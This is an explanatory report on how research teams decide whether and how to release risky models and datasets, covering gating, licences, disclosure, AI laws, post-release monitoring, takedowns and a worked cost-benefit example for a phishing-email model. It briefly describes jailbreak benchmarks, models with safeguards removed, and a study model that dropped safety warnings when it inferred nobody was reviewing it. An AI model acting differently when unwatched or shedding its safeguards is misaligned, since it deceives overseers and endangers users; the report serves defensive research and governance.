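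Publishing code without weights lets others examine the method and test it on their own models, and it costs the team almost nothing. How well this prevents misuse depends on what training costs. A misuser with Grover's code would still have needed about $35,000 for data and computing, but repeating a small fine-tuning run on a public model may cost only a few dollars. In that case, withholding the weights achieves very little if the code and training examples are both published. It also keeps outside researchers from studying the original model, and one they retrain won't be exactly the same.

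Researchers can often release a sample instead of a whole dataset. It has to represent the full collection, including the less interesting parts, or readers will get a false impression. It also has to be small. Thirty scam letters are enough to illustrate a paper, while a sample large enough to train a detector may also be large enough to train a model that imitates the text. Zellers and colleagues trained good detectors on 5,000 machine-written articles, and Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with only 6,000 examples.

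Research teams use password-protected files and marker strings to keep harmful text or test answers out of the training data of future models. A password-protected archive stops most of the programs that collect this data, even if the password is printed beside it. A marker string is a long random code that the team puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete the files that contain it. If a finished model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on the files.

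Both measures take a few minutes, and neither stops a person from opening the files. They also fail if somebody unpacks the archive and posts the contents elsewhere, or copies the text without the marker. A marker at the top of one large file protects only the part that stays attached to it, so a team should put one in every record. Even then, the marker works only if developers look for it.

A licence can forbid harmful uses. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, attached such a licence to its language model BLOOM. Writing one takes little work because standard texts exist, though companies may avoid a model if their lawyers have to interpret vague terms. Criminals ignore licences, and even the operators of ordinary-looking web applications often breach them. A licence mainly influences companies that have something to lose, and it gives hosting sites a clear reason to remove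 copies whose owners break the terms.

These measures work better together. A team with a collection of scam letters might publish the paper and thirty letters, put a marker in every record, and send the full collection to email providers that sign an agreement. A fraudster could still lie to get a copy, but would have little reason to, because so many scam letters are already public.

### Who gets access

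The most common objection to gating is that it favours well-known institutions. A reviewer can check a professor at Cornell in a minute, but may not know how to assess an independent researcher in Nairobi. Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already employ large security teams. Solaiman adds that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work for the companies that control those systems.

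Gatekeepers can also favour researchers who make them look good. OpenAI's agreement allowed it to block a partner's paper only on safety grounds, but OpenAI would decide what counted as a safety problem. Partners who expect to request access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody threatens them.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a staged release, so that critics need not fear losing their access. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once for several models, as some genetics projects do for their data. A small university could then submit one application instead of ten. A small team can't set up a board, but it can publish its criteria, promise an answer within two weeks and ask a colleague from another institution to review refusals. Anthropic addressed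 part of the access problem by scanning open-source software itself, so the volunteers who maintain it could benefit without joining the programme. It also planned to give many more organisations access for specific defensive tasks.

Shevlane responds to the wider complaint about power by arguing that publishing a model doesn't distribute power evenly either. It lets everyone use the model without giving anyone a say in how others use it. He compares AI to handcuffs, which help the police far more than the public even though anyone can buy a pair. The comparison suits surveillance software, since an employee can't use it on the boss, but it suits language models less well. A developer working in a neglected language may gain more from published weights than a company that could have trained its own model.

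Gating can also prevent other researchers from checking a result. If only the original team has the model, a mistake in its tests may go unnoticed for years, and a hosted model can change or disappear. The team can reduce this problem by keeping the exact checkpoint, promising to run other people's tests on it for a fixed number of years, and giving a copy to an independent laboratory. That laboratory can repeat the whole test behind a claim such as "this model's emails get past spam filters 27 percent of the time" without anyone publishing the model. Outsiders then have to trust the laboratory, but they no longer have to rely on the team alone. Open weights are still better for studies that depend on a model's inner workings.

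## Ethics review, disclosure and legal duties

An independent laboratory can check whether a team's results are correct, but several other outsiders have some say in whether the team should release its model at all. The team usually deals with them in this order: its own institution, the companies its findings affect, the conference, the hosting site and the law. Each covers a different part of the plan, so approval from one is weak evidence that the next will approve.

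### What a university ethics board can miss

Universities generally require an ethics board to approve research on people. US rules define a human subject as a living person with whom researchers interact, or whose identifiable private information they obtain. A phishing trial with volunteers clearly involves human subjects. Training a model on scam letters from a public archive may not, so a board might never review it, even though the model could hurt far more people than the trial. A board would have had good reason to examine Kilcher's use of bots to talk to forum users without their consent, but no obvious reason to examine his decision to upload GPT-4chan.

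Even when a board reviews a project, under US rules it is supposed to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. This makes it harder for a board to block research over likely conclusions it dislikes. But a fraudster's use of a published model is also an effect of applying the research, so a board that follows the rule closely will not consider it.

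SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, addressed part of this gap in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It found little in the federal rules about harm to people who are not research subjects, and recommended that review boards look for such harm and try to reduce it. Most of its examples involve people close to a study, such as the family of someone who takes an experimental vaccine. It also suggested that boards consider how directly the research causes the harm. Language model research contributes only indirectly to a stranger's loss from a machine-written scam, because a criminal has to decide to commit the fraud.

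The US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) acknowledged that research using data that doesn't identify anyone falls outside institutional review board review, even if the published findings harm a community. It left responsibility for that harm to researchers, their institutions, sponsors and journal editors. A letter from the board stating that a project involves no human subjects therefore means only that the board doesn't have to review it. The team still has to find someone to review the release, such as a colleague who works on fraud and has no stake in the paper.

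### The Menlo Report

US ethics boards work from three principles in the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioural research. Researchers are expected to respect people's choices, weigh harms against benefits, and share both fairly. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted these principles to computer security and added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Under it, researchers check which laws apply to their work, are open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for what they do.

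Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues also proposed that research should need ethical review if it has "human-harming potential", rather than only if it involves human subjects. A study of malware on hijacked computers might involve no volunteers, but a mistake could damage the computers of thousands of people. The same test would cover a model trained on scam letters.

Before applying the principles, a team lists everyone the research could affect. The list in *The Menlo Report* includes malicious actors, because criminals read published research and can use it to do harm that outweighs its benefits. For the scam-letter project, the list would also include the victims named in the letters, the banks the letters impersonate, email providers and future victims. The team then works out how the study and its publication would affect each group. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity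 Researchers* (2025) suggests that researchers often give ethics too little attention because they don't realise what their work could lead to. A written list makes them less likely to miss those consequences.

*The Menlo Report* recommends maximising probable benefits and minimising probable harms, but it has no method for comparing a better spam filter with a hundred extra fraud victims. It also doesn't recommend a way to enforce its principles. The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded the work, has since archived the report. In practice, conferences enforce its ideas by requiring authors to explain their decisions.

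### Telling those who can fix the problem

Coordinated disclosure usually begins with a private message to the maker of a faulty product. The researcher explains how to reproduce the flaw, the two sides agree on a date, the maker prepares a repair, and the researcher publishes once the repair is available. If the same flaw affects many companies, a body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, can coordinate between them. In the ethics guidelines for its 2026 security conference, USENIX expected researchers to report a flaw as soon as they found it unless they had strong reasons to wait. Staying silent also leaves people exposed, because somebody else may find the same flaw.

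This procedure works well for a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the company can change the model or its filters for every customer. It works badly for published weights, because people can keep using the old checkpoint after the developer publishes a corrected one. A fraudster who relies on a jailbreak to get scam letters has no reason to switch.

Users may not act on warnings about unsafe models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe, in many cases because loading the file could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these models (22 percent) named in the code of at least one public project. Other people had fine-tuned 419 new models from the flagged ones, and over 1,200 online applications used them.

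These warnings were about dangers to the user rather than misuse. A model's name in a project's code also doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and some developers may have added the name before the warning appeared. But the figures are a reason to doubt that an announcement will remove a bad checkpoint from circulation. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing warnings when software downloads a model instead of on the model's page. That could protect a careless developer, but it wouldn't protect the victims of a fraudster who already has the file.

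Disclosure is still worthwhile when nobody can recall the weights. The developer can avoid the weakness in its next model, and companies that run the current one for customers can add filters. A waiting period is harder to justify, because the number of vulnerable copies may not fall during it. A team that delays publication should be able to say who will use the time and how.

Some releases leave researchers with no product maker to warn. A model trained on scam letters, for example, doesn't exploit a fault in any one product, so no company can fix the problem with a patch. Researchers can instead send sample letters to email providers and the banks named in them. These companies can update their filters and warn their customers, but neither measure removes the threat.

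### MLCommons' release rules

When researchers publish a jailbreak test, a thorough account of which attacks work is also useful to attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, decided what to publish from such a test. The researchers tried 12 known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, but left one out of the results because of a limitation in the software that scored the answers. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from about 11 percent to 19 percent.

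Maple and colleagues base release decisions on how severe a weakness is, whether it transfers to other models, how easy it is to exploit on a large scale, whether it can be fixed, and its possible consequences. A jailbreak that works on one hosted model and yields mild insults would raise little concern on any of these criteria, and its finder could publish it soon after a repair. One that makes many open-weight models write convincing fraud in any language would transfer widely, be easy to repeat and have no complete fix.

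They also treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm. This approach is more cautious than estimating marginal risk from the average expected harm. It suits weapons better than fraud, where a release is more likely to cause many moderate losses than one catastrophe.

| Material | What MLCommons did with it |
|---|---|
| Overall grade of each model | Published |
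| Results for each type of harm, averaged over all models | Published |
| Results of each model for each type of harm | Withheld until it can report margins of error |
| Scoring rules and the judging system's error rates | Published |
| Attack prompts, templates and code | Kept for approved auditors and researchers |

MLCommons's handling of child sexual exploitation shows why ranking harms by severity isn't enough to decide what to release. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so it expects to publish them later, even though the material's lack of any lawful use seems to favour secrecy. For weapons that could kill large numbers of people, it expects never to publish more than averages over all models.

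Delaying the individual results is reasonable, because the test used only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm. If each counted as one independent test, a measured rate of 19 percent would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Applying 11 jailbreaks to each prompt narrows the margin, but not as much as using 264 separate prompts would. The automatic judge also adds errors.

The case for withholding the prompts is more mixed. MLCommons took its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a skilled misuser could find many of them elsewhere. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models to pass the test, which is a good reason for it even if the prompts would help no criminal. But outsiders then have to rely on the approved auditors. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the contributors, so it matters that some auditors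 come from outside the industry. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

### What a security conference requires

USENIX Security required every 2026 paper to include a discussion of ethics, up to a page long. For 2027, it strongly encourages this discussion but doesn't require it. Reviewers still assess the ethics of both the research and its implications, and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little discussion, which leaves more time for work with new or substantial risks. The change may reduce boilerplate, but it also gives authors less reason to look for risks they haven't noticed.

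The 2027 call still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines, in which USENIX asks them to identify everyone their work could affect and describe the harms they did and did not manage to reduce. It also asks them to justify doing the research and publishing it as two separate decisions. They can't rely only on approval from an ethics board, whose members may not know much about computer security, or on the fact that an earlier paper did the same thing. One example in the guidelines, close to the scam-letter project, is that research into why people fall for phishing can help both defenders and criminals. USENIX also acknowledges that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

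Papers for 2027 must still include an appendix that lists the artefacts and how to get them, or explains why the authors can't share them. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make an artefact public, but asks authors to show it to the reviewers if they can, and reviewers must keep it confidential. A team can therefore let reviewers examine a risky checkpoint without releasing it, and has little excuse for withholding it from them as well.

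The weakness of conference review is that it comes late. Authors who submitted on 25 August 2026 had to wait until 3 December for a decision, and USENIX allows them to post the paper online in the meantime. If they also post the model, a rejection won't undo the release. A team that wants reviewers' advice on releasing a model has to withhold it until the decision.

Conferences can also delay publication to give researchers time to work with affected companies. USENIX normally puts papers accepted in the first round for 2027 online soon after the final versions are due on 14 January, but on request it will hold a paper until the conference opens on 11 August. This gives a team almost seven more months without losing its place in the programme.

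Other venues have comparable rules. The *Ethics and Etiquette* rules for the 2027 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference make authors responsible for showing that their work meets ethical standards. The organisers may reject papers that raise serious ethical or legal concerns.

### "Not applicable" on the NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist of 16 questions. Question 11 is whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short explanation. According to the instructions, "not applicable" means that "the paper poses no such risks".

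Two papers from 2026 gave that answer for a different reason. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained models so that researchers could better predict their worst failures. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret against strings of text optimised to extract it. They marked the question not applicable because they released no trained components, and they also withheld the strings. But they wrote in their answer to question 13 that the published settings "are sufficient to regenerate them".

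Retraining the models would not cost much. Each main training run for the language model took 8 to 24 chip-hours, or about $16 to $48 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The low cost isn't alarming, since Schwarzer and Niekum designed the password game to avoid dangerous content and trained the model to leak less. "Not applicable" was probably the right answer because the models are harmless, not because they are missing from the release.

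Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built models with hidden faults to test a way of finding such faults. One model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions implied that nobody was reviewing its answers. The researchers also marked question 11 not applicable, explaining that any models with a high risk of misuse "have not been and will not be publicly released". They judged their datasets too narrow to pose a high risk.

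Keeping a risky model private is a safeguard, so "yes" would have described this decision better. But in answer to question 5, Kane and colleagues state that the supplementary material contains all the code and data needed to reproduce the results. If so, a reader could train similar models, and withholding the weights mainly adds some time and expense. The models would be of little use to a fraudster, although someone could use one to sabotage a product.

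The checklist therefore allows the same answer for a harmless project and for a risky model that its developers have withheld. Anyone who only counted the answers would miss the difference, and a reviewer who skips the explanations could too. Question 11 also doesn't cover whether readers could rebuild a withheld model from the published parts. It would be more useful to ask what they could rebuild and how much it would cost.

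Two papers can show that the wording permits this confusion, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common it is. Their checklists also don't show whether reviewers objected. Neither paper appears dangerous, so they aren't evidence that the checklist has let a harmful release through.

### The hosting site and the law

A team that publishes a model on a hosting site has to accept the site's terms, which may let the site restrict or remove the model. Training data can also come with conditions. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and WildChat's hosts now share those messages only with people they approve. A team that trains on such data should check whether the conditions restrict publishing the resulting model.

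New AI laws impose few duties on a university group that fine-tunes someone else's model. The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption becomes less certain once a team posts a model for anyone to use for any purpose. The Act's rules for models also depend on whether the model is supplied commercially. Commercial supply can be free of charge, so the rules may cover a company's free download but would not cover a student's.

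Fine-tuning alone rarely makes a team responsible for a model under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A common estimate of that computing is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²³ operations. A team then fine-tunes it on 10,000 scam letters of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. That is 15 million tokens, or one millionth of the original computation. The team would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original computation.

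California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at much larger developers. SB 53 covers developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 140 million times as many as the scam-letter project used. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

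| Law | Duties for a group that fine-tunes a model | Duties only for larger developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Normally none for the model. Above the one-third threshold, a commercial provider must document its changes, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data; open-source releases can avoid some of the documentation | For models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations: testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft |
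| SB 53 | None | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework |
| RAISE Act | None | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, a duty that may also apply to a group that turns its model into a public chatbot. Kilcher's bots would likely have conflicted with that rule.

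These laws also leave out most of the harm that a scam-writing model could do. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model helped criminals steal $500 from each of 10,000 people, the $5 million in losses would be far below that threshold.

Older laws are more likely to affect a small team. Researchers who buy criminal services, test live systems or break a company's terms of use may face legal trouble whatever they release. European data protection law can apply if the scam letters contain victims' names or addresses, and a model trained on them may repeat those details. The team should talk to a lawyer before it collects the letters, because removing a name from a dataset is much easier than removing it from a trained model.

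## What can be done after release

A team that has published a model trained on scam letters still controls its own download page, its list of approved users and any service it hosts. It can't control the copies on other people's computers, but it can find out how people use some of them and help others prepare.

The team should decide before release what would make it act. Afterwards, the people who built the model have reasons to dismiss bad news, and a public row can push them into a hasty decision. These signs would suit a small team:

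| Response | Sign that should trigger it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search for derived models and forum posts | The release itself, then any rise in downloads without an obvious cause such as a news story | Private use leaves no trace |
| Publish or update a detector | A popular altered copy, or a report from an email provider that messages are getting through | Rewriting the text weakens it |
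| Warn those affected | Evidence of a specific target, such as a forum listing that names a bank | It helps only people who can do something about it |
| Restrict new access | Repeated misuse by people who probably wouldn't bother to apply | Honest users have to apply too |
| Withdraw the artefact | Good evidence of serious harm, private data in the files, or a new test showing far more dangerous abilities than expected | Existing copies keep working |

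### Watching for misuse

Download counts can show that something has changed, but not who is downloading a model or why. A team can learn more from derived models. People who alter a model often name the original on the new model's page, so the team can search for models derived from its checkpoint and read how their makers describe them.

Most projects that use a released model will be harmless. In their survey of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the models' names and found 1,045 projects. Two security professionals spent seven days reading them and concluded that 229 used an uncensored model. Only 14 of the 229 offered services that the researchers classed as malicious, and all 14 offered erotic role-play or stories. A team that flagged every project using its model as malicious would nearly always be wrong.

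Criminal forums take even more sifting. Searches of three forums for 1,124 terms taken from model names produced 16,106 listings, of which only 32 concerned uncensored models. A team watching a single model needs far fewer search terms, but getting into the forums can create legal and safety problems, so the team may do better to ask a security company that already reads them.

Some operators also hide which models they use. One erotic role-play service renamed its two models, and Lin and colleagues identified them by reading users' discussions on Discord. A search for the original names would have missed that service, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nobody is misusing a model.

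A forum post that mentions the model is a reason to investigate, but not to withdraw the model. Sellers lie about which model they run, as the advertising around DarkBERT suggests. Instructions to the model left in the text of a published scam, or scam samples from a victim's bank that closely match the model's output, would be much better evidence of misuse.

### Detectors and warnings

After release, a team can download popular altered copies of its model, collect samples of their output and use them to update its detector. Email providers can test the updated detector on messages they have already identified as fraud. If it catches no more of these messages than their existing filters do, there is little point in distributing it.

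A published detector can do harm. OpenAI put a general detector of machine-written text online in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. In the company's own tests, the detector caught 26 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. If 10 of 100 student essays were machine-written, a detector with those error rates would flag about three of the 10 and eight of the 90 written by students. Anyone who publishes a detector should give its error rates and be ready to take it down if people use it to accuse others.

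Warnings work best when they are specific. If a bank is warned that a seller offers a chatbot imitating it, the bank can tell its customers what the messages look like and watch for payments to the accounts mentioned in them. It can do almost nothing with a general warning that criminals might be using a language model.

A public warning also draws attention to the artefact, so it is usually better to first warn the bank, the email providers and the hosting site privately, and to go public if there are too many potential victims to contact or if the private warnings have no effect. When the files expose personal details, the people concerned need to know quickly, even if the team has already deleted its copy.

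### The removal of GPT-4chan

Hugging Face first tried to restrict GPT-4chan, which Kilcher had trained on 4chan posts. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Clément Delangue, the site's chief executive, joined the discussion on the model's page three days after it went online. He said the model could stay if Kilcher added more warnings and switched off the features that let people try it in a web browser and launch it with a single click. This would have kept the files available to researchers while making the model less convenient for casual visitors to use.

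Staff later blocked access completely. The site had no content policy for such a case, so they worked out the rules while deciding it. They were responding to public criticism, not to a documented case of harm from a downloaded copy. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which people could use to study abusive language as well as to produce it.

The block kept the model from later visitors to the page, but it couldn't affect the copies from more than 1,000 earlier downloads.

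Interest in a new model is often greatest in its first days, so a withdrawal achieves less the longer it takes. If weekly downloads halve every week, the share of all downloads still to come after t weeks is:

share still to come = (1/2)ᵗ

In a hypothetical case, a model gets 1,000 downloads in its first week and half as many each week after that, for an eventual total of 2,000. Withdrawing it after one week prevents up to 1,000 downloads, while withdrawing it after four weeks prevents at most 125. Copies on other sites reduce both figures. Because delay makes withdrawal less effective, researchers have good reason to agree on what would justify it before the first bad report arrives.

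### The leak of LLaMA

Meta announced the first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and meant it only for approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central copy to delete.

Meta asked sites including GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights or tools for downloading them. These requests made the files harder to find by accident, but the torrent kept working. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops.

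A developer whose model has leaked has to decide whether to keep the application process. Keeping it may still deter people who won't search for a leaked copy, but it also makes researchers who follow the rules wait for approval to use weights that rule-breakers already have. In July 2023, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, which anyone who accepted its licence could download and most companies could use commercially.

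That decision also makes the harm from the leak hard to measure. From July, anyone who wanted to misuse a model could get a better one from Meta itself, so the leak mattered most in the months before. The models suspected in the CopyCop case came from the Llama 3 family, which Meta released openly, so that case is not evidence that the leak caused harm.

Deleted models can also return on another site. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes image models that people uploaded to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, deleted them. Civitai had removed at least 50,000 models made to recreate the likeness of real people. The reporter found the new copies using University of Zurich researchers' list of the deleted models. A team that withdraws a model can similarly keep a record of its files and search for them elsewhere.

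Withdrawing the files is still worthwhile when they contain private data or when nobody has a good reason to use them. The team should leave a notice on the page explaining what it removed and why, so that people who follow an old link don't go looking for a copy. The team should also keep a private copy for checking earlier results.

### Enforcement by hosting sites

A hosting site can remove other people's copies of a model as well as the original. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the policy wording reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

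The word "designed" is hard to apply because a model without refusals will help with malware but will also answer a novelist's questions about poisons, and its maker may have intended neither. ConductAtlas notes that the site can also moderate content outside its listed categories, so it isn't limited to acting on clear violations. It seems to have the power to remove uncensored models generally, but has chosen not to.

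In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. The uploader said this version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Visitors had to accept conditions before downloading the files.

If Hugging Face judged models by their labels, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a harmless-sounding name. But it wasn't applying that rule consistently, because other uploaders' models stayed up despite being marketed just as openly for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left the others.

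This may be because somebody reported the first model and nobody reported the rest. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes how users can report content with a button and how staff monitor discussion boards. Lin and colleagues criticised the site for depending on reports instead of looking for such models itself. Enforcement is also inconsistent for other kinds of model. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

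Checking the roughly 6,500 models that carried labels such as "uncensored" in July would be manageable. At 10 minutes per page, one person could read their pages in about 27 working weeks. Reading the pages of all the more than 3 million models now on the site would take about 250 years of full-time work, so a search for unlabelled models would have to be mostly automatic.

### Whether uncensored models should stay up

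Critics such as Alan Woodward see the site as "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward objects to offering altered models to everyone, even if experts can make their own. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that abilities close to those of the best models are now available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

Toolmakers reply that an unrestricted model isn't necessarily a tool for crime. The developer who described an altered model as an answering machine also calls the safeguards "censorship". The GitHub projects support the toolmakers' account of typical use, since only about 6 percent had a malicious purpose, and none of those involved hacking or fraud. But evidence about typical use doesn't address the critics' concern about a small number of users doing a great deal of harm. Those users are also less likely to post their projects publicly.

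GitHub has faced the same dispute over attack code. In 2021, it removed a researcher's code demonstrating flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, while hacking groups were exploiting those flaws. Security researchers objected, partly because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available and partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub first proposed removing malware tools that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it settled on a narrower rule aimed at cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware.

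That rule would do little about uncensored models. An attacker downloads the model once and runs it elsewhere, so the hosting site plays no visible part in the attack. Under a rule for models, the site has to judge what a file is likely to be used for, which gives it much more discretion.

Hugging Face has used such discretion in questionable ways. In 2023, it removed a model that apparently generated singing in an imitation of Xi Jinping's voice. Staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which banned political activities. Many countries would protect the model's output as satire, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure prompted the removal request. Sites that remove more models will make more mistakes of this kind, so they need to publish their reasons and let uploaders appeal.

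A reasonable policy would remove models whose makers promote them for crime and require people to request access to the most capable uncensored models. Security professionals could still get the uncensored models after some delay. Determined criminals could too, by lying or by altering a model themselves, but a teenager looking for an easy hacking tool might give up.

### Nvidia's purchase of the site

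The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

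In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer. He wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but did not mention uncensored models or the content policy. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site's collection large, because many people run open-weight models on its chips. It also has a reputation to protect, and a scandal over a criminal tool could make it stricter about what the site hosts.

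The agreement has not visibly changed the rules so far. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows that the version dated 10 April 2025 was still in place on 21 October 2026. The October removal came about a month after Nvidia announced the agreement, but nothing published connects the two.

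## A release decision worked through with numbers

Hosting sites enforce their rules unevenly and can't recall downloaded copies, so a team has to compare its options before it uploads anything. The team and all the numbers in this example are invented. The team wanted fresh examples for training a spam filter, so it fine-tuned an open-weight model to write phishing emails. It could now publish the model's checkpoint, a dataset of emails the model wrote, or both.

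Real teams have made this choice differently. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on real phishing emails, had it write new ones and used them to improve phishing detectors. They planned to publish the messages and the models, although they acknowledged that phishers might use the generator. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, withheld their phishing messages but released the instructions for generating them, and described this as friction, not a complete safeguard. *PhishGen* (2026), a study of machine-made phishing websites, offered its prompts and pages only temporarily, to the people checking its artefacts.

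### The calculation

The invented team starts with the simple formula for fraud. It assumes that 50 people would misuse the checkpoint and that each would send 100,000 messages a year. A comparable model is already available, so the release adds only 2 successes per million messages, and each victim loses $2,000:

50 × 100,000 × 2/1,000,000 × $2,000 = $20,000

That is 10 more victims a year. If better filters save defenders $100,000 a year, full release has a net benefit of $80,000. A team that compared full release only with releasing nothing would choose full release.

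But people who build filters mostly need the messages. Suppose the dataset alone provides 90 percent of the benefit and causes 25 percent of the harm. Its net benefit is $90,000 − $5,000 = $85,000, which is higher than that of full release. Releasing the checkpoint too would add $10,000 of benefit but $15,000 of harm.

Now suppose that no comparable model is available and the harm is ten times higher. Full release does $200,000 of harm, twice its benefit, while the benefit of releasing only the dataset still exceeds the harm by $40,000.

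The team could also give the dataset only to approved applicants. Suppose this halves the harm and, because some defenders won't apply, reduces the benefit by 10 percent. The benefit falls to $81,000, and the harm falls to $2,500 in the first case or $25,000 in the second.

| Form of release | Yearly net benefit if a comparable model is available (invented) | Yearly net benefit if none is available (invented) |
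|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and dataset, open to all | $80,000 | −$100,000 |
| Dataset only, open to all | $85,000 | $40,000 |
| Dataset only, approved applicants | $78,500 | $56,000 |

The team may not know which case it is in. If q is the chance that no comparable model is available, the expected net benefits of the two dataset options are:

open dataset = $85,000 − $45,000 × q

gated dataset = $78,500 − $22,500 × q

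The two are equal when q is about 0.29, so gating is the better choice if the team thinks q is higher than that. Full release does worse than the open dataset for any value of q.

### How the average loss changes the answer

With the other invented numbers fixed, the best option depends on how much harm full release would do. Publishing everything is best if that harm is below about $13,300 a year. The open dataset is best between $13,300 and $72,000, and the gated dataset is best between $72,000 and $648,000. Above $648,000, the team should release nothing.

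Dividing reported losses by the number of complaints in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives real averages to replace the invented $2,000.

| Average loss | Where it comes from | Harm from full release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,127 | All phishing and spoofing complaints | $11,270 | Checkpoint and dataset, open to all |
| $2,000 | Invented | $20,000 | Open dataset |
| $12,807 | Phishing and spoofing complaints that mention AI | $128,070 | Gated dataset |
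| $123,005 | Business email compromise | $1.23 million | Release nothing |

Each average leads to a different decision. None of the real averages exactly fits the formula, because people can complain about emails that cost them nothing, and many victims never complain. The AI figure comes from only 803 complaints. Business email compromise probably succeeds less often than ordinary phishing, so the last row likely overstates the harm. Before choosing an average, the team has to decide which kind of fraud its model would help with, since a model trained on fake bank alerts may be little use for imitating a company's suppliers.

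### Which estimates are weakest

The number of misusers and the number of messages they send are close to guesses. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks from the same four parts as the team's formula. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent and partly because attackers don't publish figures about their operations. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

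Asking a language model doesn't solve the problem. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate the experts for the other eight attacks, and phishing had the largest estimated increase in harm from current AI. But for the ransomware attack, which both assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase than Claude did.

The invented team could ask a security company that reads criminal forums for a plausible range for the number of misusers. If the company estimated 10 to 250, the harm from full release would be between $4,000 and $100,000. That range is too wide to settle the decision, because the team would do better to publish everything if the harm were at the low end but to gate the release if it were at the high end.

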